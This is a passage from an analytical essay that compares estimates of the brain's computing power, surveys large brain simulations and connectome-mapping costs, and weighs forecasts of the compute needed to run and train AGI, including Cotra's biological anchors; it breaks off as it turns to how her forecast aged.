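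The result is about a million times Carlsmith's best guess. Comparing the factors with the geometric midpoints of Carlsmith's ranges shows where the difference comes from.

| Factor | Dettmers | Carlsmith | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 8.6 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 | about 3 |
| Times per second | 200 | 0.3 | about 630 |
| Operations each time | 6,250 | 10 | about 630 |
| Total FLOP/s | 1.1 × 10^21 | 10^15 | about 1 million |

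Their synapse counts are nearly the same. Half of the remaining gap, on a logarithmic scale, comes from how often neurons are assumed to fire, and the other half from how much computation each firing is assumed to require.

Steven Byrnes mainly disputes the number of calculations needed. Multiplying synapses by branches means doing a separate calculation for every pair, although in most pairs the synapse isn't on that branch or even on the same dendrite. Byrnes would first add up the effects of the synapses on each branch and then combine the branches. For 10,000 synapses and 250 branches, that takes about 10,250 steps instead of 2.5 million, a reduction of about 240-fold.

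He also objects to how Dettmers handles time. Dettmers combines each of the last five states of a synapse with each of the last five states of a branch, which gives 25 combinations. Byrnes would instead update a single current state, as simulations of physical systems normally do. He expects another 10-fold saving because most synapses are inactive at any moment. Together these changes reduce the estimate about 50,000-fold, to around 2 × 10^16. Byrnes asks readers not to treat that as his own estimate, because he only wanted to show that 10^21 is not a minimum. In a December 2025 note, he said he had become more confident in this part of his argument.

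The objection seems right, and the time steps have another problem. Dettmers got his five steps by dividing the time a person takes to recognise an object into video frames, at 30 a second. He then multiplied by 200 firings a second, but if a step lasts a thirtieth of a second, 30 updates a second would be enough.

Purkinje cells, the large neurons of the cerebellum, show how much Dettmers's estimate depends on multiplying synapses by branches. He gives each cell 100,000 synapses and 10,000 dendritic branches. By his method, the brain's 100 million Purkinje cells would need 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, about half of his total for the whole brain, although they are only about 0.1% of its neurons. If the computer added up the synapses and branches separately, with the same time steps, these cells would need about 10^16 FLOP/s.

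His omission of gene regulation and protein signalling is a better argument for a high figure, at least for a faithful simulation, because both affect how neurons behave. But it doesn't make 10^21 a lower bound on the computing needed for intelligence. Byrnes argues that building an AI inspired by the brain is much easier than understanding the brain, because engineers can build something that does the same job without reproducing every process in a cell. He admits this part of his case is mostly intuition.

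Dettmers replies that evolution has heavily optimised the brain because it needs so much energy. He thinks it naive to expect much simpler algorithms from people who don't yet know how the brain learns. This is evidence that the brain uses energy efficiently, but it doesn't show that a computer has to repeat the brain's steps, because programmers aren't limited, as evolution was, to slow cells that grow from a compact genome.

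Dettmers's figure of 10^21 isn't a good estimate for a basic simulation either. He says that simulators can reproduce realistic neural activity with approximations that take little computing, and that he chose the more demanding convolutions because a network built from them can learn. His figure is best used as a pessimistic estimate for imitating neurons with complicated dendrites, and Beniaguev and colleagues' neuron model leads to a similar number. For judging whether hardware could run a human-level AI, 10^15 is the better central figure, with a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17.

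### Is the brain already close to the physical limit?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, argues that the brain is within about a factor of 10 of the practical limit on energy efficiency for a machine of its size. If so, hardware that matched the brain's efficiency could not improve much further. If the brain were instead a million times less efficient than the limit, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching it.

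He supports the claim with two calculations. The first is for wiring. The brain has about a billion metres of axons and dendrites, or 10^18 nanometres, carrying about 10 bits a second. He puts the minimum cost of reliable signalling at 10^-19 joules per bit for each nanometre:

10^18 × 10 × 10^-19 = 1 watt

The second is for synapses. Cannell treats each synaptic event as an analogue multiplication with about 8 bits of precision. Random noise limits the precision, and averaging it out takes about 100,000 charged particles, or 10^-15 joules, per multiplication. At 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications a second, that comes to 0.1 to 1 watt. He puts the brain's actual consumption at about 10 watts, so the brain seems to waste little energy.

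The wiring calculation drew the most criticism. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that copying a bit from one tile to the next uses energy. Byrnes replied in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that the voltage in a short wire rises along its whole length almost at once, so nothing copies or erases a bit at every nanometre. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* gives a counterexample to any minimum energy per distance: a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

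Byrnes attributes the high energy use of real wires to a mismatch in voltage. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to carry a clear signal. Chips use the higher voltage for both, and since energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, the wires use roughly a million times more than they need to. Engineers could in principle put a tiny voltage converter in front of every transistor, or replace transistors with mechanical switches that respond to a millivolt. Byrnes thinks the physics is sound but doesn't expect either in commercial chips soon. So Cannell seems wrong about the fundamental limit but may still be roughly right about the next decade or two.

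Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had given a talk on Cannell's view, organised a prize contest for checking these claims. He reports in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that the debate made him much more sceptical of that view, though he still finds many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. He describes himself as a layman, so his change of mind is weaker evidence than the arguments behind it.

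One commenter there argued that counting synaptic operations per joule doesn't show how efficiently the brain thinks. FLOP/s measures how many results a chip delivers, but a synaptic operation isn't defined by the results it delivers. Even if every synapse were perfect, a different method might reach the same conclusions with far fewer operations.

Carlsmith's range is more useful for comparison because it covers the computing needed to do the same tasks as the brain. The table shows three of his figures divided by the brain's 20 watts, alongside Rubin's 16-bit efficiency and Ho and colleagues' median estimate of the efficiency ceiling for ordinary chips.

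| FLOP/s needed to match the brain | Per joule at 20 watts | Rubin's efficiency, brain = 1 | Ceiling for ordinary chips, brain = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 3.5 | 580 |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 1/29 | 6 |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 1/2,900 | 1/17 |

If matching the brain takes 10^15 operations per second, chips would have to become 29 times as efficient to equal it and could then improve only another 6-fold. Cannell reached a similar conclusion from his model of wires, whereas this estimate comes from the limits of ordinary chips. With 4-bit arithmetic, chips would need only about a 3-fold improvement to match the brain and could then improve about another 90-fold. If the brain's figure is 10^13, Rubin is already more efficient than the brain. If it is 10^17, ordinary chips would never catch up in 16-bit arithmetic.

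But an AI system doesn't have to run on 20 watts. A participant in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* pointed out that the dispute would not be decisive even if a server with human-level AI used 1,000 times as much power as a brain. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $2 an hour.

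## Would 10 to 100 times be enough to simulate a human brain?

A 10- to 100-fold gain would probably be enough to simulate every neuron in a human brain in real time, if each neuron is modeled very simply. Supercomputers already run such simulations about 65 times slower than real time, though with fewer synapses than a real brain. More detailed neuron models would need a far larger gain. Whole brain emulation, a simulation faithful enough to behave like one particular brain, would remain impossible on any hardware until researchers have much better data about brains.

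### The largest simulations so far

Most large simulations use point neurons, which represent each cell by a single voltage. The voltage changes with each arriving spike and leaks away between spikes. When it crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. Multi-compartment neurons take much more computing because they divide each cell into a tree of segments, each with its own voltage and currents.

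In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated 100 billion simple neurons, more than the human brain has, but one second of brain activity took 50 days on a cluster of 27 processors. The table compares his run with later ones. The figures for Japan's K computer come from a survey in *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023).

| Simulation | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Seconds per simulated second |
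|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 27 processors | 100 billion | nearly 1,000 trillion | point | 4.3 million |
| Random network, 2013 | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | point | 2,481 |
| Sheet of cortex, 2019 | K computer, 63,504 nodes | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | point | 322 |
| Human brain, Fudan University | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | point | 65 to 119 |
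| Macaque visual areas, 2025 | 32 GPUs | 4.1 million | 24 billion | point | about 15 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | 9 million | 26 billion | hundreds of compartments | at most 32 |
| Human brain, 2026 | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | 86 billion | 100 trillion | point | not given |

The most widely quoted figures for the 2013 run are slightly lower, at 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses, with about the same running time of 40 minutes.

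Between 2013 and 2019, the computing time per neuron on the K computer fell 25-fold without any change in hardware, partly because the later model connected neurons according to distance, which reduces long-range traffic. Better software and a model that was easier to simulate therefore increased speed as much as a decade of progress in chips might. *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model*, the paper on the 2019 run, predicted that the supercomputers of the 2020s, with about 100 times the K computer's performance, would be able to simulate a whole human brain. The prediction was right for simulations that use point neurons.

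The Fudan team based its model on brain scans of one of its own members. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) divided the brain into small blocks, gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter, and connected the neurons at random with probabilities taken from the scans. Simulating one second took 65 seconds when neurons fired about 7 times a second and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. The model's cortical neurons have 1,000 inputs each on average, while real ones can have 10,000. Multiplying the stated averages gives only 24 trillion connections, half the reported number of synapses, perhaps because each connection acts through two kinds of receptor and the team counted both.

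In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) doubled the number of synapses on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. They do not say how much brain activity they simulated, so nobody can calculate the slowdown from their paper.

Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that JUPITER, Europe's new exascale supercomputer, could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, similar to the human cortex. The largest network they actually ran had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of another machine. To test larger networks, they had four GPUs each build their share of a network whose other parts did not exist. This method can check memory use and set-up time, but not how fast the full network would run.

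### What more detail costs

The mouse simulation gives a useful measurement of what detailed neurons need. According to GeekWire (2025), Fugaku took no more than 32 seconds for each simulated second, and Feng and colleagues report an estimated speed of 7.31 × 10^15 operations per second. The cost per simulated second is therefore

7.31 × 10^15 × 32 = 2.3 × 10^17 operations

or about 26 billion for each of the 9 million neurons. At the same cost per neuron, 86 billion neurons would need 2.2 × 10^21 operations per second to run in real time. This is probably too high for a whole human brain, because about 80% of its neurons are in the cerebellum and most of those are small. The 16 billion neurons of the cortex alone would need 4 × 10^20.

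So the requirement of about 10^21 FLOP/s, which Dettmers reached by a doubtful method, is roughly right for simulating neurons with many compartments. But even the mouse model is simplified. Neulite, the project that wrote the simulator, describes the neurons as perisomatic, meaning that only the region around the cell body has the currents that produce spikes. The model therefore leaves out the dendritic spikes on which Dettmers based his estimate. It also leaves out learning and neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave.

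Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that a macaque brain with 6 billion neurons could fit on Fugaku. His claim concerns capacity, and if each neuron took as much computation as in the mouse model, Fugaku would need almost six hours to simulate one second of brain activity.

### Why the arithmetic units wait

Brain simulations use very little of a computer's peak arithmetic speed. The simulation on LineShine sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FP64 operations per second, about 1% of the 2.2 × 10^18 combined peak of the nodes it used. The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku ran at just under 2% of the computer's peak. Lu and colleagues say that memory size, memory access and communication limit their simulation, and Golosio and colleagues say that spike exchange is the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons.

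Synapses take up most of the memory. Golosio and colleagues put 2.53 billion of them on a GPU with 64 gigabytes, which allows about 25 bytes per synapse for its target neuron, strength, delay and the tables used to look it up. The LineShine simulation needed at least 4,608 nodes with 576 gigabytes each, which comes to about 27 bytes per synapse. At 25 bytes each, 100 trillion synapses need 2.5 petabytes. The Fudan machine had only 0.22 petabytes of GPU memory, less than 5 bytes for each reported synapse. Golosio and colleagues say the Fudan simulator does not store information about individual synapses, which would explain how the model fitted in memory.

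A program can also avoid storing synapses by recreating them whenever it needs them. If a random number generator chose the original connections, restarting it from the same number produces the same connections again. Feng and colleagues combined this method with a more compact index and cut memory use to 22% on part of the brain model. The method works only if synapses never change, so it can't be used to simulate a brain that learns.

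When a spike arrives, the processor looks up thousands of synapses and does a little arithmetic for each. If each of 100 trillion synapses receives one spike a second, the machine has to read 2.5 × 10^15 bytes a second and may do less than one operation per byte. By the roofline rule, an H100 needs about 300 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy with 16-bit numbers. The synapses for one incoming signal can be stored together in memory, but the neurons they affect are scattered across it. Two parts of the program may also need to update the same neuron at once, so one has to wait unless the programmer has divided up the neurons in advance.

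Sending spikes between nodes is also inefficient, because networks work best with packets of 4 to 8 kilobytes, while the average message in the LineShine simulation was 357 bytes. Each of the machine's 295,000 processes had to communicate with about 19,000 others on average. Some brain regions also fire much more than others, so a few processes get most of the traffic.

Spikes in a real brain take time to travel, which makes the brain easier to simulate. In the LineShine model the average delay was 76 simulation steps, so the program could collect many spikes into one packet and send them while it calculated something else. This made the simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as one using standard communication routines. Such techniques are a good reason to expect more progress from software, but the spare time they use is no longer available for later improvements.

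### The requirements against the gains

The table shows how many chips a real-time simulation needs. It assumes that a chip today does 10^15 operations per second, about as many as an H100 does in 16-bit arithmetic. The three requirements correspond roughly to adding up spikes as they arrive, updating every synapse each millisecond, and modelling the inside of each neuron. The memory row assumes 100 trillion synapses that take 25 bytes each, and the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory.

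| Requirement | Chips today | Everything 10 times better | Everything 100 times better | Memory bandwidth 8 times better, capacity 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 125 |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 125,000 |
| Room for the synapses | 31,000 | 3,100 | 310 | 10,000 |

The last column is the most realistic for the mid-2030s. It assumes that memory bandwidth limits the simulation, so the job that needs a million chips today would still need 125,000.

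For the two lower requirements, memory capacity matters more than arithmetic. A simulation that needs only one chip's arithmetic still needs 31,000 chips to store its synapses, unless it recreates them as needed. That number is already manageable, since xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips in March 2025. 31,000 H100s could read their entire memory about 40 times a second, which would be plenty for one spike per synapse per second if the reads were orderly. Because they aren't, real simulations run slower than bandwidth alone would suggest.

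The counts in the first three rows assume that every chip runs at full speed. At 1% of peak, a simulation that needs 10^18 useful operations per second would take 100,000 chips today and about 12,500 after an 8-fold gain. A rich company or government could manage either. At 2% of peak, 10^21 useful operations per second would take 50 million chips today and about 6 million after an 8-fold gain, which looks out of reach. If scientists accepted the mouse model's 32-fold slowdown, they would need about 200,000 of the improved chips.

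The Fudan run suggests a similar answer for simple neurons. It was 65 times slower than a brain. An 8-fold speedup would make it about 8 times slower, and a 10-fold speedup 6.5 times slower. A 100-fold speedup would make it faster than a brain. Doubling the number of synapses to 100 trillion might double the run times.

Adding chips would also shorten the running time, but only up to a point. On LineShine, the whole-brain model ran at 94% efficiency when it moved from 4,608 nodes to 18,432. A model half the size dropped to 71% on 18,432 nodes, because the nodes no longer had enough calculation to keep them busy while data moved between them.

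Whether a simulation needs to run in real time depends on its purpose. A researcher studying ten seconds of an epileptic seizure can wait 11 minutes for the result. But a simulated brain that has to learn like a child would need 65 years for each year of childhood at the present speed. An 8-fold gain in speed would reduce that to 8 years.

### Machines built like brains

Neuromorphic chips avoid some of these problems by putting small memories next to the circuits that act as neurons and sending data only when a neuron fires. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) reports that IBM's 2014 TrueNorth chip had a million neurons and 256 million synapses and used 65 milliwatts. Matching the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take about 390,000 of these chips. Not counting the links between them, they would use only about 25 kilowatts,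 as much as a few dozen GPUs, but their neurons would be very simple.

Nobody has built such a machine, and IBM has stopped supporting TrueNorth. IBM did simulate a TrueNorth system with 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses on an ordinary supercomputer, but the simulation ran 388 times slower than real time. DeepSouth, a neuromorphic machine due to start in 2024, had a planned speed of 228 trillion synaptic operations per second. That would be enough for 100 trillion synapses each receiving about two spikes a second, if the machine could hold that many synapses.

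More recent neuromorphic chips have a smaller advantage over GPUs in ordinary arithmetic. Katti and colleagues list Intel's Loihi 2 at 15 trillion operations per joule and the H100 at 5.65 trillion. Rubin reaches about 15 trillion in 4-bit arithmetic, so GPUs have roughly caught up on this crude measure. Neuromorphic chips are still better suited to sparse spikes, but they are hard to program and have few customers. They could make brain simulation much cheaper by the mid-2030s if someone paid for a large machine, but there is little commercial reason to do so.

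### What hardware cannot supply

Wang and Aimone (2024) write in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* that computers are nearing the ability to simulate the human brain at scale, and ask whether its size or its complexity will be the bigger challenge. The evidence points strongly to complexity. A simulation needs a wiring diagram (a connectome), the strength of each synapse, the electrical properties of each neuron and some way to check the result. Scientists have none of these in full for the human brain.

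Both human-scale models with realistic anatomy take their wiring from MRI scans, which show bundles of fibres between regions but not single connections or the direction in which signals travel. The programs fill in the rest at random. On LineShine, the synapse strengths were also random, and the synapses could not learn, because Feng and colleagues considered the biological evidence too weak to set learning rules.

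The tests of these simulations are also weak. The Fudan model matched its subject's resting brain scans with a correlation of 0.93, but the researchers had adjusted it to fit those scans. When they fed it a signal derived from the subject's visual area during a picture-rating task, the average correlation across the brain was 0.53. The model also predicted his ratings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.575.

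These scans measure blood flow in blocks of hundreds of thousands of neurons, so very different networks could produce the same result. Lu and colleagues did the fitting with a network of only 200 million neurons and found that much larger networks built from its settings gave highly consistent signals. Because the test can't distinguish a network of 200 million neurons from one of 86 billion, it can't show that a simulation has the right synapses.

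The fruit fly's wiring diagram has helped researchers predict some of what its neurons do. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fly's brain built from a connectome of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the overall strength of the synapses with one adjustable number. When they switched on the model's sugar-tasting neurons, it correctly predicted neurons that make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a model with the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion, which let them estimate the neurons' unknown properties.

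So wiring alone can predict more than one might expect, at least for simple reflexes. Computing power was hardly an obstacle, since 50 million synapses at 25 bytes each fit in 1.25 gigabytes. Years of work on the connectome made these models possible.

### The state and cost of brain mapping

To map a connectome, researchers cut a brain into very thin slices, photograph them with electron microscopes, and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a functional wiring diagram of part of the mouse's visual cortex, which records both the neurons' connections and their activity. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* describes a whole mouse connectome as coming within reach and a human one as a more distant goal.

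Correcting mistakes has been the most expensive step. For a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. At that rate a human brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people, and cost $6 trillion at $20 an hour. The essay predicts that better AI tracing will reduce this quickly, which seems likely because the task is mostly recognising shapes in images. The scan would need 1,500 to 4,000 workers at its peak, about as many as a large factory employs, and finishing it in three months would take about four times as many.

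Storage would be a smaller problem. By one estimate, a very detailed human connectome would take up a zettabyte, or 10^21 bytes. At the 1.4 cents per gigabyte that Backblaze paid for disks in 2022, one copy would cost $14 billion. If disk prices fell by a factor of two to five, that would drop to $3 to $7 billion.

But a connectome is mapped from a dead brain and doesn't directly show how strong each synapse was or how each neuron responded to its inputs, so researchers also need recordings from living brains. They have recorded nearly all the neurons of small transparent animals such as worms and young zebrafish. For the mouse, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) calls single-cell imaging of the whole brain physically infeasible for now, because deep tissue scatters and absorbs the light. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021)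 extrapolates from past progress and estimates that recordings of every neuron in a mouse were then 20 to 100 years away.

### When might it happen?

*Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends in related fields* (2025), by Jun Igarashi, who worked on the mouse simulation, extrapolates exponential trends in supercomputing, the classification of cell types, the mapping of connections and the recording of neural activity. Igarashi estimates that simulating a whole brain at the level of cells could become feasible around 2034 for a mouse and around 2044 for a marmoset, a small monkey. He expects it later than 2044 for a human.

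Computers have already run models with 86 billion neurons, but Igarashi's dates also depend on when there will be enough measurements to make a model realistic. He assumes that all four trends will continue, and the slowest one sets the date. The dates could slip if supercomputers improved more slowly than he assumes, but faster improvement would probably hardly change the human date, because the measurements would still be missing.

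Neuroscientists are more cautious about emulation, which has to reproduce an individual brain. The survey *What are memories made of* asked neuroscientists when someone would first emulate a member of each of three species.

| Species | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (a roundworm) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

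These are median answers, and forecasts a century ahead are little more than guesses. They also may not allow for AI that does much of the research, which could greatly speed up mapping and model building. The forecast for the worm is the most informative, because the typical neuroscientist expects its emulation to take until about 2045 even though it has only 302 neurons, biologists have had a map of its wiring since the 1980s, and a laptop could simulate it in great detail.

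## How much computing does artificial general intelligence need?

Estimates of the computing needed to run an AGI range from less than one present-day GPU to about a million. The low end looks more likely, and current AI systems already do hours of skilled work on a few GPUs or fewer. Estimates of the computing needed to train an AGI range from less than was used to train the language model GPT-3 in 2020 to hundreds of trillions of times as much as the largest training run of 2024.

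### Running AGI on a gaming PC

Steven Byrnes, who disputed Dettmers's figure for the brain, argues for a low estimate. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card could run human-level AGI at human speed. The system would have to do new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and researchers would have three years to make the software efficient once it is widely known how to build such a system.

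Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes and mostly picks low values: 10^14 synapses, at most one spike a second at each, and one operation per spike. That makes 10^14 FLOP/s, slightly more than the 0.83 × 10^14 of an RTX 4090. He considers 10^14 a very conservative upper bound. A program that used the brain's learning methods directly, without imitating neurons, might need 100 times less, though he admits he has no justification for that number.

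He uses old video games to show how much computing power imitation can take. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 ran at 3 megahertz. A perfectly faithful software imitation struggled to keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster. Rougher imitations that played the same games ran well on 25-megahertz PCs.

Byrnes's argument about memory is weaker. At one byte per synapse, a brain would fill 100 terabytes, while an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory. Byrnes thinks people store far less than their synapses could hold. He guesses that GPT-3, compressed to 100 gigabytes, contains 100 times as many facts about language and the world as a person knows, so a person's share would take about 1 gigabyte. About a tenth of the cortex stores this kind of knowledge, which gives 10 gigabytes for the whole cortex. In 2024 he raised his limit to 100 gigabytes because of people like Kim Peek, who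 reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes kept his 75% estimate, but 100 gigabytes is about four times the card's memory, so a handful of cards seems a better guess than one.

Jacob Cannell objected that GPUs reach their peak speed only on large, dense blocks of numbers, while the brain's connections are sparse. If a program filled the gaps with zeros, it would need about 10^17 FLOP/s. If it fetched each synapse from memory, it would need 100 RTX 4090s to read 10^14 bytes a second. This fits the findings on memory from real brain simulations, but it assumes that an AGI would need a circuit as large as the brain's. Byrnes replies that GPT-3 uses about a tenth as many operations per "thought" as the language areas of the cortex. That comparison is very loose because it counts producing one word as a thought.

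### A million dollars an hour

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, come to nearly the opposite conclusion. Their "transformative AGI" does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and companies have to be using it on a large scale by 2043. They estimate that the brain does 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, in three steps:

- They start from 10^15 to 10^16.
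- They multiply by about 1,000 because Beniaguev and colleagues needed a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate one real neuron.
- They multiply by about 100 because a neuron that fires once a second could have fired 100 times, and has to work out each time whether to do so.

They assume that an H100 does 10^15 useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour. AGI would then need 100,000 to a million H100s, which would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. Their target is $25 an hour, so the cost has to fall by about five orders of magnitude.

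They expect hardware to provide one or two of the five orders of magnitude. If the recent trend continues for 15 years, computing will become about 38 times cheaper, and they give a 48% chance of at least a 100-fold improvement. The rest has to come from software that needs less computing than the brain. They are very unsure how much computing AGI would need, so they spread their probability evenly over ten orders of magnitude, from 10^16 FLOP/s or less to 10^25 or more. Combining the two distributions gives a 16% chance that AGI will cost less than $25 an hour. Combinations that come out at almost exactly $25 count as failures, and counting them as successes would raise the figure to about 25%.

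The table applies their H100 price to several estimates. Byrnes reports the fourth, which is the median of 108 forecasts on the website Metaculus in early 2023. It refers to human-level AI five years after its first demonstration.

| FLOP/s needed | Cost per hour in 2023 | If computing gets 10 times cheaper | If it gets 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Byrnes) | $0.25 | $0.03 | less than 1 cent |
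| 10^15 (Carlsmith's central figure) | $2.50 | $0.25 | $0.03 |
| 10^17 (top of Carlsmith's main range) | $250 | $25 | $2.50 |
| 3 × 10^17 (Metaculus) | $750 | $75 | $7.50 |
| 10^20 (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low) | $250,000 | $25,000 | $2,500 |
| 10^21 (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, high) | $2.5 million | $250,000 | $25,000 |

The disagreement is therefore almost entirely about the brain. A 10- to 100-fold gain in hardware would determine whether the computing for AGI is affordable only if AGI needs about 10^17 or 10^18 FLOP/s. If it needs 10^15, the computing would already have been cheap in 2023, and if it needs 10^20, the computing would still cost 100 times too much after a 100-fold gain.

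Both their multipliers seem too high for this purpose. The factor of 100 disappears if a program calculates only when spikes arrive. The factor of 1,000 comes from the computing that one kind of network needed to copy a neuron's behaviour in detail, and thinking may not require all that detail.

Hardware is also only part of the reason for their low forecast. They multiply ten probabilities:

| Condition | Probability |
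|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't lead to a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Depressions don't | 95% |

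Multiplying their probabilities together gives 0.4%. If cheap computing were certain, the result would be 2.5%. If chip production were no obstacle either, which they think likely if AGI needs little computing, it would be 5.4%. Also leaving out robots, which an AGI doesn't need for intellectual tasks, raises it to about 9%. Anyone who expects AGI by 2043 therefore has to disagree with some of their estimates for factors other than hardware.

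Another condition is learning speed. An AI cook that improves its recipe after each soufflé can't bake 100 in sequence faster than a person can, however fast its processor. Companies could avoid this limit by using simulations or many robots that share what they learn, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt this will work for every job in time.

### What current models cost to run

Today's language models give a rough test of these costs. A model does about two operations per parameter for each token, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, needs 3.5 × 10^11 operations per token. At five tokens a second, about as fast as people read, that is 1.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Even if memory limits slowed an H100 to a tenth of its useful speed, it could serve 57 users at once, for about 4 cents an hour each.

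AI agents work faster than this, and many models are larger. A model that used ten times as many parameters per token and produced 100 tokens a second would need 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At the same low utilisation, it would occupy three or four H100s and cost about $9 an hour. These figures cover renting the chips but not the developer's profit or the cost of training. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so the real figure could be several times higher or lower.

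None of these models is a transformative AGI, so they don't refute Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. But they make an assumption of 10^20 FLOP/s look less plausible, because they do a lot of skilled work with less than a hundred-thousandth of that.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a draft report that became the standard reference on how much computing it takes to train such a system. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* summarises it. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the training compute in six ways, each based on biology:

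- **Lifetime:** what a brain computes from birth to the age of 32. At 10^15 FLOP/s this would be about 10^24 FLOP, but Cotra's median is 10^28, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.
- **Neural network (three anchors):** what it would take to train a network that does as many operations per second as the brain. The anchors differ in the "effective horizon", the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has helped. It is up to 17 minutes for the short anchor, up to 12 days for the medium one and up to 32 years for the long one.
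- **Genome:** the same, but with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and with a long horizon.
- **Evolution:** everything that all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 10^21 animals alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm on average.

The neural network anchors use a simple product:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × horizon in seconds × number of data points

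Cotra used about 10^16 for the first factor. According to a reader's comment on her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), her median for the last factor was 22 trillion. With a horizon of 30,000 seconds, near the middle of the medium range, the product is about 7 × 10^33, within a factor of 5 of her median for that anchor.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, similarly estimated the computation a brain does over a childhood by multiplying 10^18 FLOP/s, a median of published brain estimates, by 18 years. The table compares these estimates with some actual training runs. Byrnes's row assumes 10^14 FLOP/s for 20 years.

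| Estimate or training run | FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's brain figure, over 20 years | 6 × 10^22 | |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | |
| Google's PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10^24 | |
| Largest run of 2024 | about 2 × 10^26 | |
| Carey's childhood | 6 × 10^26 | |
| Lifetime anchor | 10^28 | 5% |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10^30 to 10^35 | |
| Short-horizon network | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome anchor | 10^33 | 10% |
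| Medium-horizon network | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are too low. The medians also don't show how uncertain her estimates are, since her full range runs from about 10^24 to 10^50. Even the evolution anchor may not be a safe upper limit, because it leaves out the computing needed to simulate the environments in which the animals learned, as *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out.

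If training compute grew 3.6-fold a year after 2024, the largest run of 2026 would use about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. That is within a factor of 4 of the lifetime anchor but less than a ten-thousandth of the short-horizon anchor. However, Cotra's figures are based on the algorithms of 2020, and better algorithms have since made each operation more useful.

If Byrnes's brain figure is right and a machine could learn as efficiently as a person, GPT-3's training used about five times the computing needed for AGI, and computing has not been the obstacle since at least 2020. He notes that raising a person to be a 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much computing as a year of that engineer's work. In an estimate based on language models, the same ratio is several hundred million. His only good explanation for the difference is that the algorithms are different.

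### How her forecast aged

To turn the anchors into dates, Cotra made three assumptions about what developers could afford:

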